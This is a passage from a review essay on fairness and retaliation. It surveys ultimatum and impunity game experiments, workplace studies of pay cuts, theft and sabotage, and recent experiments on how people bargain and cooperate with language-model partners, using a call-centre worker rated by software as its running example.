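The most likely reason is that the responders had settled on a rule and applied it to human and computer proposers alike. They saw 324 offers from both in random order, on screens that differed only in the proposer's name. Turning down €2 also cost a responder only about two and a half cents on average, because the experimenters paid out just four randomly chosen rounds. The mixed order can't be the whole explanation, because Sanfey's participants also saw both kinds of offer and treated them differently, though they saw far fewer offers. There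 were also only 18 responders, and their acceptance rates varied greatly.

The responders' brain activity suggests that they noticed who was making the offer. Alexopoulos and colleagues measured the medial frontal negativity, an electrical signal that appears about a quarter of a second after an event and tends to be larger when the event is worse than expected. This signal varied with the fairness of offers from people but not of offers from the computer. The researchers conclude that a proposer's intentions may affect how a responder first evaluates an offer without determining whether they accept it.

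The findings therefore conflict less than the acceptance rates suggest. When another person kept the rest of the money and each participant dealt with only one kind of proposer, as in the experiments of Falk and Bellemare, adults still retaliated against offers set by chance, though less than against offers made by people. The experiments in which nobody collected the computer's share can't show how people would treat a machine that earns money for its operator.

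Neither family of theories explains behavior well when there is a third player. Falk and colleagues mention a 2001 study by John Kagel and Katherine Wolfe, who paid a bystander whenever the responder rejected an offer. Many responders still rejected offers, even though doing so left them with less than the bystander and so only replaced one inequality with another.

### Refusing when it hurts nobody

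All of the theories predict that the responder will accept an unfair offer in the impunity game, where the proposer keeps his share even if she refuses hers. If she refuses $2 out of $10, she ends up $8 behind him instead of $6, so she should accept if she hates inequality. She should also accept if she wants to punish the proposer, because refusing does him no harm.

Yet in three experiments that Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues published in 2009, about 30 to 40 percent of responders turned down unfair offers in impunity games, roughly half the rate in the ultimatum game. Responders refused about as often in a version where the proposer never found out what they had done, so those responders can't have been trying to send him a message.

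Yamagishi explains rejection as a response to a kind of insult. Taking the $2 means going along with being treated as an inferior, so people refuse it to keep their self-respect, whatever happens to the proposer. His group developed this idea in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012). If people rejected unfair offers out of a general love of fairness, they should also treat others better in other games. The researchers found no correlation between rejecting unfair offers and treating others better in the dictator game, the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma. Most of the rejecters whom Brañas-Garza and colleagues studied did split money evenly as dictators, but that alone doesn't show that they are fairer than people who accept.

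In *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016) tested whether more generous people are more likely to reject unfair offers. They compared 16 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with 28 similar people who had not. The donors rejected unfair offers no more often than the others. But people who reported more everyday courtesies, such as holding doors open, rejected more of the moderately unfair offers, which suggests that rejection has more to do with upholding social norms than with kindness.

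People may also refuse in impunity games because the experimenter is watching. *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* (2012) describes a version with stricter anonymity. Some responders still refused in private, but more did so when others could see. Concern for reputation may therefore explain part of what looks like self-respect.

The economist Julio Rotemberg's *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* presents a model in which people become angry when others show less than a minimum of concern for them. The model's implications for machines are unclear. A low offer chosen by dice doesn't show that anyone lacks concern, and one chosen by a program does so only if the responder blames whoever wrote or installed it. But people might find it degrading to be judged by a machine at all, and experiments with AI proposers are a better guide to this than experiments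 with dice.

A 2023 experiment at Utrecht University is evidence against the idea that anger drives refusals. Half of its 156 students proposed either an even split or an 80:20 split without knowing whether they were playing the ultimatum game or the impunity game, which only the responders knew. Unfair offers were therefore about as common in both games, and responders had no reason to expect otherwise. Over 48 rounds, responders rejected 33.3 percent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 percent in the impunity game.

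The responders nevertheless reported more anger about unfair offers in the impunity game, where they could do nothing to the proposer. The researchers attached electrodes to four responders in each session. The frowning muscle became slightly more active after unfair offers, but this did not predict who would refuse. The medial frontal negativity predicted who would refuse among people whom a separate test had classed as prosocial. The researchers conclude that people refuse because they want to respond to unfairness or restore equality, and that they restrain their anger when refusing would achieve neither.

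The difference between the two games is the strongest part of this evidence, because the experimenters controlled which game people played. The physical measurements are only correlations. The brain signal was linked to refusal in opposite directions at two neighbouring electrodes, which the researchers interpret as a shift to the left side of the head. The students also rated their anger only after all the rounds.

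It is unclear why so few students in Utrecht refused in the impunity game. Yamagishi had suggested that people refuse more often when the instructions use the words "accept" and "reject", but the Utrecht instructions used those words too. A better explanation may be that some of Yamagishi's participants doubted that their decisions had real consequences, because the experiments fixed how many unfair offers they saw or asked about hypothetical ones. In both sets of experiments, people refused less often when refusing no longer hurt the proposer. Refusals fell by about half in Yamagishi's experiments and by about four fifths in Utrecht.

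The Utrecht results suggest that if Mira's refusal would affect nobody behind the software, she would probably take the Saturday shift and be angrier than if she could have punished someone for the rating. So an operator can't conclude that its workers think its ratings are fair just because they never refuse anything.

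## How do people react when they are treated unfairly at work?

A worker with a grievance has many more options than a responder in the ultimatum game, who can only accept or reject. Skarlicki and Folger (1997), in *Retaliation in the Workplace*, asked workers at an American factory how their colleagues got even with the company. The list had 17 items, including damaging equipment, taking supplies home, calling in sick when healthy, working slowly on purpose and gossiping about the boss. It also included Mira's response, refusing to work weekends or overtime when asked.

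Many of these, like low effort in the gift-exchange game, need not cost the worker anything, but they still hurt the employer.

### Outcomes, procedures and personal treatment

Organisational justice is how fair people at work think their outcomes, the procedures and their personal treatment are. Because it refers to perceptions, a workplace where people are cheated can still score well.

Outcomes are things like pay, ratings and promotions. The psychologist J. Stacy Adams argued in 1965 that workers compare what they get with what they put in, and that they try to correct the balance when they feel underpaid. Mira's calls deserved a rating of four, but she got a two, so her outcome is unfair no matter how the company chose the rating.

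For procedures, researchers mostly use six criteria from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal:

- *Consistency*: the procedure treats people alike from one case to the next.
- *Lack of bias*: the decider's own interests and prejudices stay out of it.
- *Accuracy*: the decision rests on good information.
- *Correctability*: someone can put mistakes right.
- *Representativeness*: the people affected have a say.
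- *Ethicality*: the procedure meets ordinary moral standards.

A manager who skims three of Mira's calls at the end of a bad day fails on consistency and accuracy. Software that applies one formula to every call is consistent even if the formula is wrong, but it fails on correctability if nobody can change a score.

According to *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996), fair personal treatment means clearly explaining the reasons for a decision and treating the people affected with dignity and respect when carrying it out.

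Skarlicki and Folger wanted to know which of these failings makes workers retaliate. They had 167 of the factory's workers rate the fairness of their pay, the company's procedures and their supervisor's conduct. Randomly chosen colleagues on the same shift reported how often each worker had done any of the 17 things in the past month. Both groups answered on five-point scales.

| Procedures | Personal treatment | Change in retaliation for each extra point of pay fairness |
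|---|---|---|
| Fair | Fair | −0.01 |
| Unfair | Fair | −0.11 |
| Fair | Unfair | +0.21 |
| Unfair | Unfair | **−0.38** |

Only the last figure differs reliably from zero. Workers who thought their pay was unfair retaliated more only if they also thought the procedures were bad and their supervisor was rude. Either good procedures or a decent supervisor seemed to make up for the lack of the other.

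This was one survey at one factory, and a worker who already resents the company may rate everything about it as unfair. Skarlicki and Folger also concede that nobody can observe intent, since people take long coffee breaks for many reasons. *Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey at 18 fast-food restaurants, had somewhat different results. Perceptions of unfair procedures helped predict how much theft employees saw around them, but perceptions of unfair outcomes and personal treatment did not.

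### The same pay cut, explained two ways

A stronger test would give people the same bad outcome and vary only how the company treats them. *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) came close to this by studying a manufacturer that cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks at two of its plants after losing two large contracts.

Greenberg randomly assigned two plants with the same pay cut to different meetings announcing it. At one plant, the company president spent about 90 minutes with the workers. He said how much he regretted the cut, showed charts of the company's cash flow, promised that everyone would share the loss and took questions for an hour. At the other, a vice president announced the cut in about 15 minutes, offered little explanation and no apology, and said he had a plane to catch. A third plant, where pay stayed the same, served as a comparison.

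Greenberg measured theft by the share of tools and supplies that went missing without explanation. During the ten weeks, this share averaged 3.7 percent at the plant without a pay cut, 5.7 percent where the president had explained the cut and 8.9 percent where the vice president had announced it. Twelve of the 52 workers at that last plant resigned, compared with one at the other two plants combined. Theft fell once normal pay returned.

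The workers who heard the president felt almost as fairly paid as before, although they were earning 15 percent less. On a scale from 20 to 90, their average rating of their pay's fairness fell from 61 to 60. At the vice president's plant, the average rating fell from 57 to 40.

The experiment has serious weaknesses. It compares only three plants, so a difference in local habits could explain some of the result. The two meetings differed in length, warmth, detail and the rank of the speaker, and Greenberg could not tell which mattered. He also could not trace thefts to individuals, or tell whether the thieves wanted to hurt the company or to make up for lost pay.

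### Police officers and tyre builders

Two studies of larger disputes measured retaliation through the quality of people's work. *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (Mas, 2006) examined 383 pay disputes between New Jersey cities and their police unions. State law barred the police from striking. Instead, each side proposed a raise, and an arbitrator had to pick one of the two. Before the rulings, cities where the police lost looked much like cities where they won, which makes the comparison fairly convincing.

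In the year after losing a ruling, police solved about 10 fewer crimes a month per 100,000 residents than before, while those who won solved about 6 more. This gap, about 12 percent of the average, opened around four months after the ruling. Officers seem to have been selective, since the rulings made a clear difference to how many assaults, robberies and burglaries they solved but no visible difference for murders and rapes.

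All of these officers got a raise, and the two sides' proposals were typically only about 1.5 percentage points apart. How well the officers worked afterwards was predicted by how far the raise fell short of what their union had asked for, and especially of what they could reasonably have expected, but not by the size of the raise itself. This fits Akerlof and Yellen's idea that workers hold back when pay falls below a level they consider fair, although plain disappointment would produce much the same pattern. An arbitrator had made the decision, so the officers could hardly blame the city alone.

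*Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations* (Krueger and Mas, 2002) studied a more bitter dispute at the Bridgestone/Firestone tyre plant in Decatur, Illinois. In early 1994 the company demanded 12-hour rotating shifts and 30 percent lower pay for new workers. The union went on strike that July, the company hired replacements, and the two sides did not settle until December 1996. Years later, many Firestone tyres turned out to have treads that could come off at speed. After allowing for the number of tyres and their age, Krueger and Mas found that tyres from Decatur attracted more than four times as many damage and injury claims if they were built during the dispute. Tyres built during the dispute also did worse in the company's own stress tests.

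Complaints were most common for tyres made in two periods: early 1994, when the regular workers were still there and the company was demanding concessions, and late 1995 to early 1996, when returning strikers worked beside the people who had replaced them. Tyres from the months when replacements did much of the work drew relatively few complaints, so untrained replacements don't explain the pattern well. The timing points to anger or friction in the plant, but it doesn't show that anyone built a bad tyre on purpose. Tired workers and careless inspectors could have contributed too.

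In both cases, much of the harm fell on people outside the dispute. Krueger and Mas estimate that the excess defects from Decatur killed more than 40 people. Bridgestone/Firestone lost more than half its market value in the four months after the 2000 recall, but that was six years after its managers made the demands.

### What one-day jobs show

Police officers and tyre builders expect to bargain with their employers again, so they may work badly now to get a better deal later. To rule out that motive, Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2010), in *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?*, hired 68 people to catalogue books at a German university for a single six-hour day. The advertisement said pay would probably be €15 an hour. When the workers arrived, some were told they would get €10, some €20, and the rest €15. None knew they were in an experiment.

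Workers on €10 entered 21 percent fewer books than those on €15, and the gap lasted all day. Yet €10 was more than student assistants in Germany usually earned. Like the police, the workers apparently judged their pay against what they had expected. Workers on €20 got more than they expected but entered no more books than those on €15.

Even this fairly strong reaction might not deter an employer from cutting wages. A worker paid €15 an hour cost €90 for the day and entered about 219 books, or 41 cents a book. A worker paid €10 an hour cost €60 and entered about 173, or 35 cents a book. The lower-paid workers also made fewer mistakes. An employer who cared only about the cost of cataloguing would therefore still cut the wage, because the savings on pay were larger than the loss from slower work.

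People reacted less strongly in other experiments. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2021) hired 446 people to stuff envelopes, mostly for charities, in 20-minute batches. For the last two batches, one charity kept its pay at $7, doubled it to $14, added a gift-wrapped thermos or cut the pay to $3. None of these changes had a detectable effect on how many envelopes people filled.

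That result is evidence against the idea that workers retaliate against every pay cut. But even an extra 20 cents for each envelope raised output by only 12 percent. If people can't easily work much faster or slower at this task, resentful and contented workers will fill about the same number of envelopes. Workers may also have been reluctant to take out their annoyance on a charity.

DellaVigna and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments, in which they asked people to stay on after the job was done. In one, people who received no extra pay or gift worked an average of 2.5 minutes longer, and a surprise gift of $15 added another 5.6 minutes. Goodwill had a visible effect when people had a real choice about how much to do. Neither experiment tested a pay cut, so it is unclear whether resentment would have had a similar effect.

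Workers who are paid more than they expected may work harder only briefly. In Gneezy and List's *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work* (2006), some workers hired to enter data in a university library or raise money door to door received a higher wage than they had expected. They worked considerably harder for the first few hours, then no harder than the other workers. The employer would have got more work for its money by paying the market wage.

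Resentment does not seem to fade as quickly as the effect of a generous wage. The cataloguers on €10 were still slower in their sixth hour, and the gap between winning and losing police forces lasted about a year. Perhaps people soon get used to a generous wage but keep noticing a stingy one. Mas suggests that colleagues could also keep a grievance alive by talking about it, which people who work alone for a day cannot do.

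### Do employers see it coming?

Retaliation restrains employers only if they expect it, and they learn to expect it, at least in the laboratory. Kuang and Moser (2009), in *Reciprocity and the Effectiveness of Optimal Agency Contracts*, let "firms" offer a contract that paid workers just enough to make full effort worthwhile. A worker who gave full effort earned 20 units after the cost of that effort, and the firm earned 82. A worker who made the least possible effort earned 15, and the firm earned about 10. Workers could therefore reduce the firm's earnings by more than 70 units by giving up 5 of their own.

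Some workers punished the firm or turned down the cheap contract even when the firm had no other contract to offer. Many more did so when the firm could have offered a more trusting contract, like the one in the gift-exchange game. In the later rounds, firms offered the trusting contract more often than the cheap one. Players were anonymous and changed identification numbers each round, so no firm was trying to win back a particular worker.

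The best-known evidence on real employers comes from the economist Truman Bewley, who interviewed more than 300 business people, union leaders and others in the American Northeast during the recession of the early 1990s. He wanted to know why firms so rarely cut pay even when many people were looking for work. Managers told him that a cut would damage morale and drive good workers away, which would cost the firm more than it saved.

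Kube and colleagues object that interviews show only what managers believe, or like to say, and not how workers respond to a pay cut. This matters less for evidence about deterrence, because whether a threat deters managers depends on what they believe. A bigger worry is that managers may give flattering reasons for decisions they made on other grounds.

Payroll records offer some evidence that managers avoid cutting pay because they fear retaliation. If they do, they should be most careful with workers who can choose how hard or how well to work. *Why Wages Don't Fall in Jobs with Incomplete Contracts* (Fongoni, Schaefer and Singleton, 2024) linked the pay of British employees to a survey of their managers. The estimated chance of a cut in basic pay from one year to the next was 20.6 percent where managers thought employees had no discretion over how they did their jobs, and 11.6 percent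 where managers thought they had some. The study can't show that discretion caused the difference, and most of the difference is between occupations, such as lecturers and air traffic controllers, that also differ in many other ways.

Employers don't always look far enough ahead. Mas estimated from New Jersey cities' bargaining that they were willing to pay at most about $487 to avoid each extra crime that followed when police lost in arbitration. He calls this figure very low and suggests that city managers may not have foreseen the consequences of the police losing. Fear of retaliation also protected the pay of some workers at the expense of others' jobs. Bewley's managers often preferred layoffs to pay cuts, partly because laid-off workers can no longer hurt morale at work.

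### Fair-looking procedures

Greenberg's president cut his workers' pay by as much as the vice president did, but the president's workers stole less. Fairness heuristic theory, which the psychologist Allan Lind set out in 2001, offers an explanation. Colquitt et al. (2015) count it among the main theories in the field. People who accept an authority's decisions may benefit from cooperating, but they also risk being exploited. Workers can seldom find out directly whether a boss deserves their trust, so they look for signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to speak or a respectful explanation. They form an impression early and then use it as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, when deciding whether to go along with later decisions.

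Procedures matter so much to people partly because outcomes are hard to judge. Mira knows she got a two, but she hasn't heard her colleagues' calls and doesn't know what they scored. In experiments in the 1990s, Kees van den Bos, Lind and others found that people use the procedure to judge their own outcome mainly when they don't know what others received.

The shortcut is reasonable, since a boss who listens and explains is probably more trustworthy than one who does neither. But an employer can show these signs of fairness without being fair. Greenberg writes that explanations work only if workers perceive them as honest. The workers in his study had little way to check the president's charts, so they would presumably have been just as calm if the figures had been wrong.

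An employer can also make a loss harder to notice. In a laboratory experiment described by one of its designers in *Free download* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2022), participants playing employees shirked so much after an open pay cut that their employers would probably have done better to leave wages alone. Employees reacted much less when their wage stayed the same but inflation reduced its value.

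Employers seem more willing to cut pay when workers are better informed. Fongoni and colleagues found that pay cuts were less common where workers had more discretion in their jobs, but this link was weaker where managers said they told employees about upcoming changes. They also cite a 2022 laboratory experiment in which workers reacted less to a pay cut if they knew the employer's profits had fallen for outside reasons. In the same experiment, employers cut wages more sharply when they knew workers had this information.

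An honest explanation can prevent pointless retaliation, as when a firm has lost its contracts and the alternative is layoffs. But when a firm could afford to pay, the same explanation prevents the retaliation that was the only thing that might have stopped it from underpaying. Suppose Mira's two comes with a chart of her call scores, a polite paragraph about how the company treats every call alike, and a link to an appeal form. She may well take the Saturday shift, whether or not anyone reads the forms.

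## Do people punish and reward an AI in bargaining and cooperation games?

In the workplace studies, people set the pay and explained the cuts. To find out whether someone like Mira would react differently to software, researchers have to keep the treatment the same and change only its source, which is easier to do in a game. In older experiments, the computer's offers came from simple programs. In recent ones, people bargain with language models, which can reason about what to offer, and a human beneficiary sometimes collects what the model earns.

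### Unfair offers from an AI

The largest of these experiments found almost no difference between the lowest offers people would accept from a person and from ChatGPT. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five games online. ChatGPT sometimes made decisions for one of the two players, but that player still received the money. In the ultimatum game, responders stated the smallest share of 10 units they would accept. On average, they wanted 4.12 units if the other player made the offer and 4.17 if ChatGPT made it on that player's behalf. More than 1,900 people answered both questions, so the difference is probably not due to chance, but it is only half a percent of the money.

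*Ultimatum Bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) also found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. It made no difference whether the algorithm imitated human behaviour or maximized its own gains, or whether participants got an explanation of how it worked.

In *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025) found that, over 21 rounds of the ultimatum game, people rejected offers that gave them the smaller share more often when an AI made them than when a person did. They were also less likely to reject offers that gave them the larger share if the offer came from an AI.

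Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, ran a longer bargaining game with 78 students in Osaka. Two players divided 100 points, each worth 40 yen, and a responder who rejected an offer could make a counteroffer. The responder's points kept only 40 percent of their value in the second stage and 16 percent in the third. A third of the students bargained with each other. Another third bargained with GPT-5.4 and knew that nobody would receive its points. The rest also bargained with GPT-5.4, but under a payment rule that could turn its points into another student's pay.

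Students accepted 85.3 percent of opening offers below 50 points from other students and 86.0 percent of those from GPT-5.4. They accepted 97.6 percent when a person might benefit from the model's earnings.

People's opinions about rejecting unfair offers also show no reliable difference between an AI and a person. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,505 American adults how socially appropriate it would be to reject each possible split in an ultimatum game. Participants earned a bonus if their answer matched the most common one, so they had a reason to report what they thought others approved of. Across all the splits, they rated it more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model acting for a person than one from the person directly, but the reliable differences were all at offers of 6 or more out of 10. Perhaps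 people think it is ruder to turn down a generous offer from a person than from a machine.

The same researchers asked 1,153 British adults about the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer. They rated a language model's decision as less appropriate than a person's for every gift from £0 to £7 out of £10. The American sample, however, did not think that a model's stingy offers deserved rejection more than a person's. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that the results differ because rejecting an offer also costs the responder money.

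| Study | Set-up | Response to low offers |
|---|---|---|
| Ozkes and colleagues | One-off offers, with or without a human beneficiary | Generally alike for people and algorithms |
| Dvorak and colleagues | ChatGPT decides for a person, who gets the money | Smallest acceptable share is 41.2 percent from a person, 41.7 percent from ChatGPT |
| Borthakur and colleagues | 21 rounds | More rejections when an AI makes the offer |
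| Fu and colleagues | Ten rounds, nobody gets GPT-5.4's money | 14.7 percent rejected from people, 14.0 percent from GPT-5.4 |
| Fu and colleagues | Ten rounds, a student may get GPT-5.4's money | 2.4 percent rejected |
| Niszczota and Antoniou | People rate rejections of a model acting for a person | Equally appropriate for both |

### Why the results disagree

The presence of a human beneficiary can't explain the pattern by itself. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, there was always a human beneficiary, and people were very slightly harder on the AI. In Osaka, people were much easier on the AI when there might be a human beneficiary.

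Repeated play doesn't explain the differing results either. Borthakur's participants played many rounds and rejected the AI more often, but in the last five of their ten rounds, the Osaka students were more likely to accept an unfair offer from GPT-5.4 than one from a person. Fu and colleagues suggest that the students came to see other people's low offers as deliberate and the model's as less so. But the students may simply have learned that rejecting the model's offers achieved nothing, because it started each round with no memory of the previous one and made nearly the same offer each time.

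The size of the offers probably matters more. GPT-5.4 opened with 40 points in 253 of 260 cases, which the researchers define as unfair but which is not insulting. Most people accept 40 percent from anybody, so the near-identical acceptance rates in Osaka are weak evidence of how people would respond if an AI offered 10 or 20.

The model's habit of offering 40 also affects another result. In all 18 student rejections of GPT-5.4 in the condition without a beneficiary, the student's own counteroffer would have brought in fewer points than the rejected offer. The same was true of only 11 of the 15 rejections between students. This difference follows almost automatically from the size of the offers and need not mean that students were more determined to punish the AI. A student who turns down 40 and then demands all 100 gets 100 × 0.4 = 40 points at best, so any counteroffer that leaves the model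 something is a loss. A student who turns down 30 from another student and asks for 80 can get 80 × 0.4 = 32, which is a small gain.

The way the questions were asked may partly explain the similar answers. Dvorak's participants answered for a human and an AI partner one after the other, and someone who wants to seem consistent might give nearly the same number twice. But the same people answered in the same way in the other games and clearly distinguished between humans and ChatGPT there, which makes it more likely that their views about unfair offers really are much the same for both.

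Differences in stakes can explain why one study found fewer rejections than another, but not why people treated humans and AI differently within a study, since the money at stake was the same for both.

People who refuse unfair offers from other people mostly refuse them from a language model too. The remaining difference is small in the largest study, and its direction is uncertain. In Sanfey's 2003 experiment, by contrast, people rejected a computer's low offers less often than a person's.

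People may not be rejecting the AI's unfair offers out of anger, however. The Osaka students reported less anger and disappointment with GPT-5.4 than with each other. Fewer of them said they had rejected or retaliated against its unfair offers, yet they rejected just as many. When nobody received the model's points, a rejection hurt only the student, as in the impunity game. Confusion about the rules is an unlikely explanation, because every student had to pass a quiz that included this kind of calculation. Yamagishi's idea that people reject unfair offers to keep their self-respect fits these results better than the idea that they want to punish the other side.

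### When a person collects the AI's money

In Osaka, the number of rejected unfair offers fell from 18 to 3 when a person collected the AI's earnings, although the theories of fairness and reciprocity predict more rejections in that case.

Fu and colleagues think that the students didn't want to harm a third person. The beneficiary had not chosen the offer, and a rejection would have cost him money for something the model did. This is plausible, but the payment rule also gave each student in this condition a reason to hope that others would be lenient with the AI. Half the time, she received the points she had won herself. The other half, she received the points that a GPT-5.4 player in her role had won from another student. Some students may have been lenient themselves because they hoped others would be. Workers underpaid by an AI evaluator would usually lack this motive, because they don't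 usually share in its profits.

The rule also halved what a student could expect to lose by rejecting an offer, because the student's own points counted only half the time. This should have led to more rejections, so it can't explain the drop.

The instructions didn't say that a rejection might reduce another student's pay, so students had to infer this from the rule about their own pay. Afterwards, 24 of the 26 said they had known it, though the question itself revealed it, and 11 said it had influenced their decisions. With so few people in each condition, a few students who rejected offers repeatedly could account for many of the 18 rejections. The difference is still statistically significant in a test that allows for repeated decisions by the same person, but the evidence is weaker.

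Ozkes and colleagues report that participants were more willing to forgo higher payoffs when an algorithm's earnings went to a human, which could mean two opposite things. A proposer forgoes money by offering more than she needs to, which helps the beneficiary, while a responder forgoes money by rejecting an offer, which hurts the beneficiary. If the effect came from proposers, it shows the same consideration for the beneficiary as in Osaka, but in a different role. The Osaka proposers offered GPT-5.4 almost the same average amount when nobody benefited (38.2 points) as when somebody might (38.3), and they offered other students 41.7. If the effect came from responders, the two experiments contradict each other, because the Osaka students took more money when a person might benefit.

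Alicia von Schenk, Victor Klockmann and Nils Köbis reviewed the instructions from more than 160 experiments with machine partners and found that the experiments differed widely in what happened to the machine's earnings and in what participants knew about it. In their own experiment, people showed stronger social preferences and more reciprocity towards a machine when a person received its earnings.

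In most of these games, the beneficiary has no control over the AI, whereas an operator chooses its AI evaluator and can change it. Dvorak's experiment comes closest to the operator's situation, because some players could choose whether to let ChatGPT decide for them. Other players were no less considerate towards those who had chosen this than towards those whose decisions ChatGPT had taken over at random. In some versions, players could also adjust ChatGPT to their own preferences, for example by choosing between selfishness and altruism, and this made no difference to how others treated them. But no player could simply tell ChatGPT to make low offers, as an insurance company could set its software to give low ratings.

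### Teaching, avoiding and letting go

Rejecting an offer can serve a purpose beyond the current round if the AI learns from it. In Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, some participants in an ultimatum game were told that their choices would train an AI. They accepted fewer unfair offers, which lost them money, even when they would never encounter the AI they were training. Perhaps people will pay more to punish a machine if they believe the punishment changes it. They have little reason to believe this about most AI evaluators. If Mira refuses her Saturday shift, her refusal probably never enters the data used to train the call-scoring software.

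Some people would rather not deal with an AI. In *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022), 480 participants played a version of the ultimatum game in which responders chose their opponent. Many preferred a human to an autonomous AI even when this cost them money. Avoiding the AI could put pressure on an operator whose customers can go elsewhere, but it is closer to leaving than to punishing, and it doesn't depend on how fair the AI's offers are.

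In other settings, people push back less because they trust the machine's numbers. Fu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Shen and Jin in which participants imagined making purchases. Their counteroffers stayed closer to the original offer when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, and they thought the algorithm's price was more accurate and better informed. The effect was strongest among people from poorer backgrounds. Laboratory games rarely capture this, because both players can see exactly how much money there is and what an even split would be, whereas Mira can't see what a fair score for her calls would be.

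Unfair treatment by an AI may also make people less willing to punish unfairness by other people. *AI-induced indifference* reports on four experiments with 2,425 people, some of whom received an unfair share from an AI and others from a human. In the first experiment, people treated unfairly by the AI were less likely to spend money afterwards on punishing an unfair person in an unrelated decision. The later experiments suggest that this happened because people blamed the AI less than they would have blamed a human, and so felt less desire to punish injustice in general. If the same happens at work, employees whom an AI has evaluated unfairly may be less likely to punish a manager for his own unfair decisions.

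### The machine penalty

People cooperate less with partners they believe are machines, an effect researchers call the machine penalty. The other games in Dvorak's experiment show the extent of this penalty. In the stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst. In the trust game, the trustor could send only 2 units, which became 6 for the trustee.

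| Decision | When a person decides for the partner | When ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sends money in the trust game | 74 percent | 62 percent |
| Returns in the trust game, out of 6 units | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56 percent | 49 percent |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76 percent | 70 percent |
| Offers in the ultimatum game, out of 10 units | 4.81 | 4.53 |

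People who had used ChatGPT before showed about the same penalty as those who had not. But the experiment used an early version from January 2023, so it measured reactions to a technology that most participants barely knew.

A real AI may also play differently from a human, so people may be responding to its play rather than to the fact that it is an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) ruled this out by using only human players. In groups of three, 2,234 Americans bargained over 12 points for ten rounds. Any two players could close a deal and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and players did not know their own label.

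In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 a round on average and those labelled human earned £0.879, so the AI label cost players about 18 percent of their earnings. Part of the gap arose because AI-labelled players joined the final deal less often, in 83.5 percent of rounds compared with 88.2 percent for human-labelled players. But about 70 percent of it came from the smaller amounts AI-labelled players received when they were part of a deal. They earned less even when all three players agreed.

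In their first proposals, human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind offered an average of 3.3 points to the human-labelled opponent and 2.4 to the AI-labelled one. AI-labelled players, who did not know that others saw them as AIs, made a similar distinction. The difference did not shrink over the ten rounds. The gap in earnings between human-labelled and AI-labelled players was nearly twice as large when two of the three players had the human label as when two had the AI label.

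AI players gained little from representing a person. Some groups read that the AI players represented humans, and others that they acted independently. Human-labelled players had an advantage of 15 pence a round when the AI represented humans and 16 pence when it acted independently. The estimate is too imprecise to exclude a modest benefit, but it agrees with the other experiments. Dvorak's participants knew that ChatGPT was playing for a person and still gave it less, and the Osaka proposers offered the model no more when somebody might collect its points. People seem reluctant to take money from the person behind an AI, but they don't seem to feel they owe that person much.

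Godazgar and colleagues found that the AI label alone lowered what a player got. Because this machine penalty isn't a response to unfairness, it doesn't restrain an operator the way retaliation does. An operator can escape such a penalty only by using people or hiding the AI, not by making the AI fairer. The penalty may not be entirely fixed, though, as Godazgar and colleagues cite other experiments in which it shrank or disappeared when the artificial partners behaved fairly or when the players shared a norm of cooperation.

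In a 2025 public goods experiment by Kinga Makovi and colleagues, nearly 2,000 participants could reward or punish partners they believed were humans or machines. Rewards alone and punishments alone each increased cooperation with supposed machines, but people cooperated equally with supposed humans and supposed machines only when rewards and punishments were combined.

Punishing machines more would not necessarily strengthen the informal check. If players punish machines because they dislike or distrust them, they will also punish some machines that contributed their share, just as antisocial punishment falls on people who contributed theirs.

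### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

Low cooperation with an AI in the prisoner's dilemma could come from mistrust or from a willingness to take advantage. In Dvorak's version, each player earned 5 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 8 and a lone cooperator 1. A player who expected her partner to defect could therefore gain 2 by defecting too, and one who expected cooperation could gain 3 by exploiting it.

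In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), a series of nine experiments, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues tried to determine whether people cooperate less with AI because they mistrust it or because they are more willing to exploit it. Participants expected an AI partner to be about as cooperative as a human one, but they were less likely to return its cooperation. Mistrust could not explain this, since participants expected the AI to cooperate and took advantage of that to earn more at its expense.

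Dvorak's participants, by contrast, trusted ChatGPT less. They expected it to cooperate less than a person would, but it always cooperated in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Mistrust can't be the only reason for their behaviour either. Trustees decide how much to return assuming the money has already arrived, so the partner can no longer let them down. They still returned less when ChatGPT had made the decision to send the money.

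Whether people exploit an AI or distrust it may depend on superficial features of the machine. Bazazi and colleagues (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, gave human and AI partners gender labels. Participants exploited female-labelled AI partners more than female-labelled humans, and distrusted male-labelled AI partners more than male-labelled humans. Culture seems to matter too. In a later comparison by Karpus and others, Americans exploited cooperative artificial agents more than people, while participants in Japan treated the two much alike.

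The penalty does not appear in every task either. Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025) had 500 people divide resources between agents who had supposedly estimated the number of dots in a picture, a task in which participants had no favour to return. The researchers expected more discrimination against AI agents than against humans. Participants favoured agents whose estimates matched their own, and did so to a similar degree for human and AI agents.

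### What fairness earns an operator

Weak positive reciprocity towards an AI may be harmful even though a machine can't be disappointed, because the prospect of goodwill is one reason people with power treat others well. A manager, for example, may rate people fairly because he will need favours from them later.

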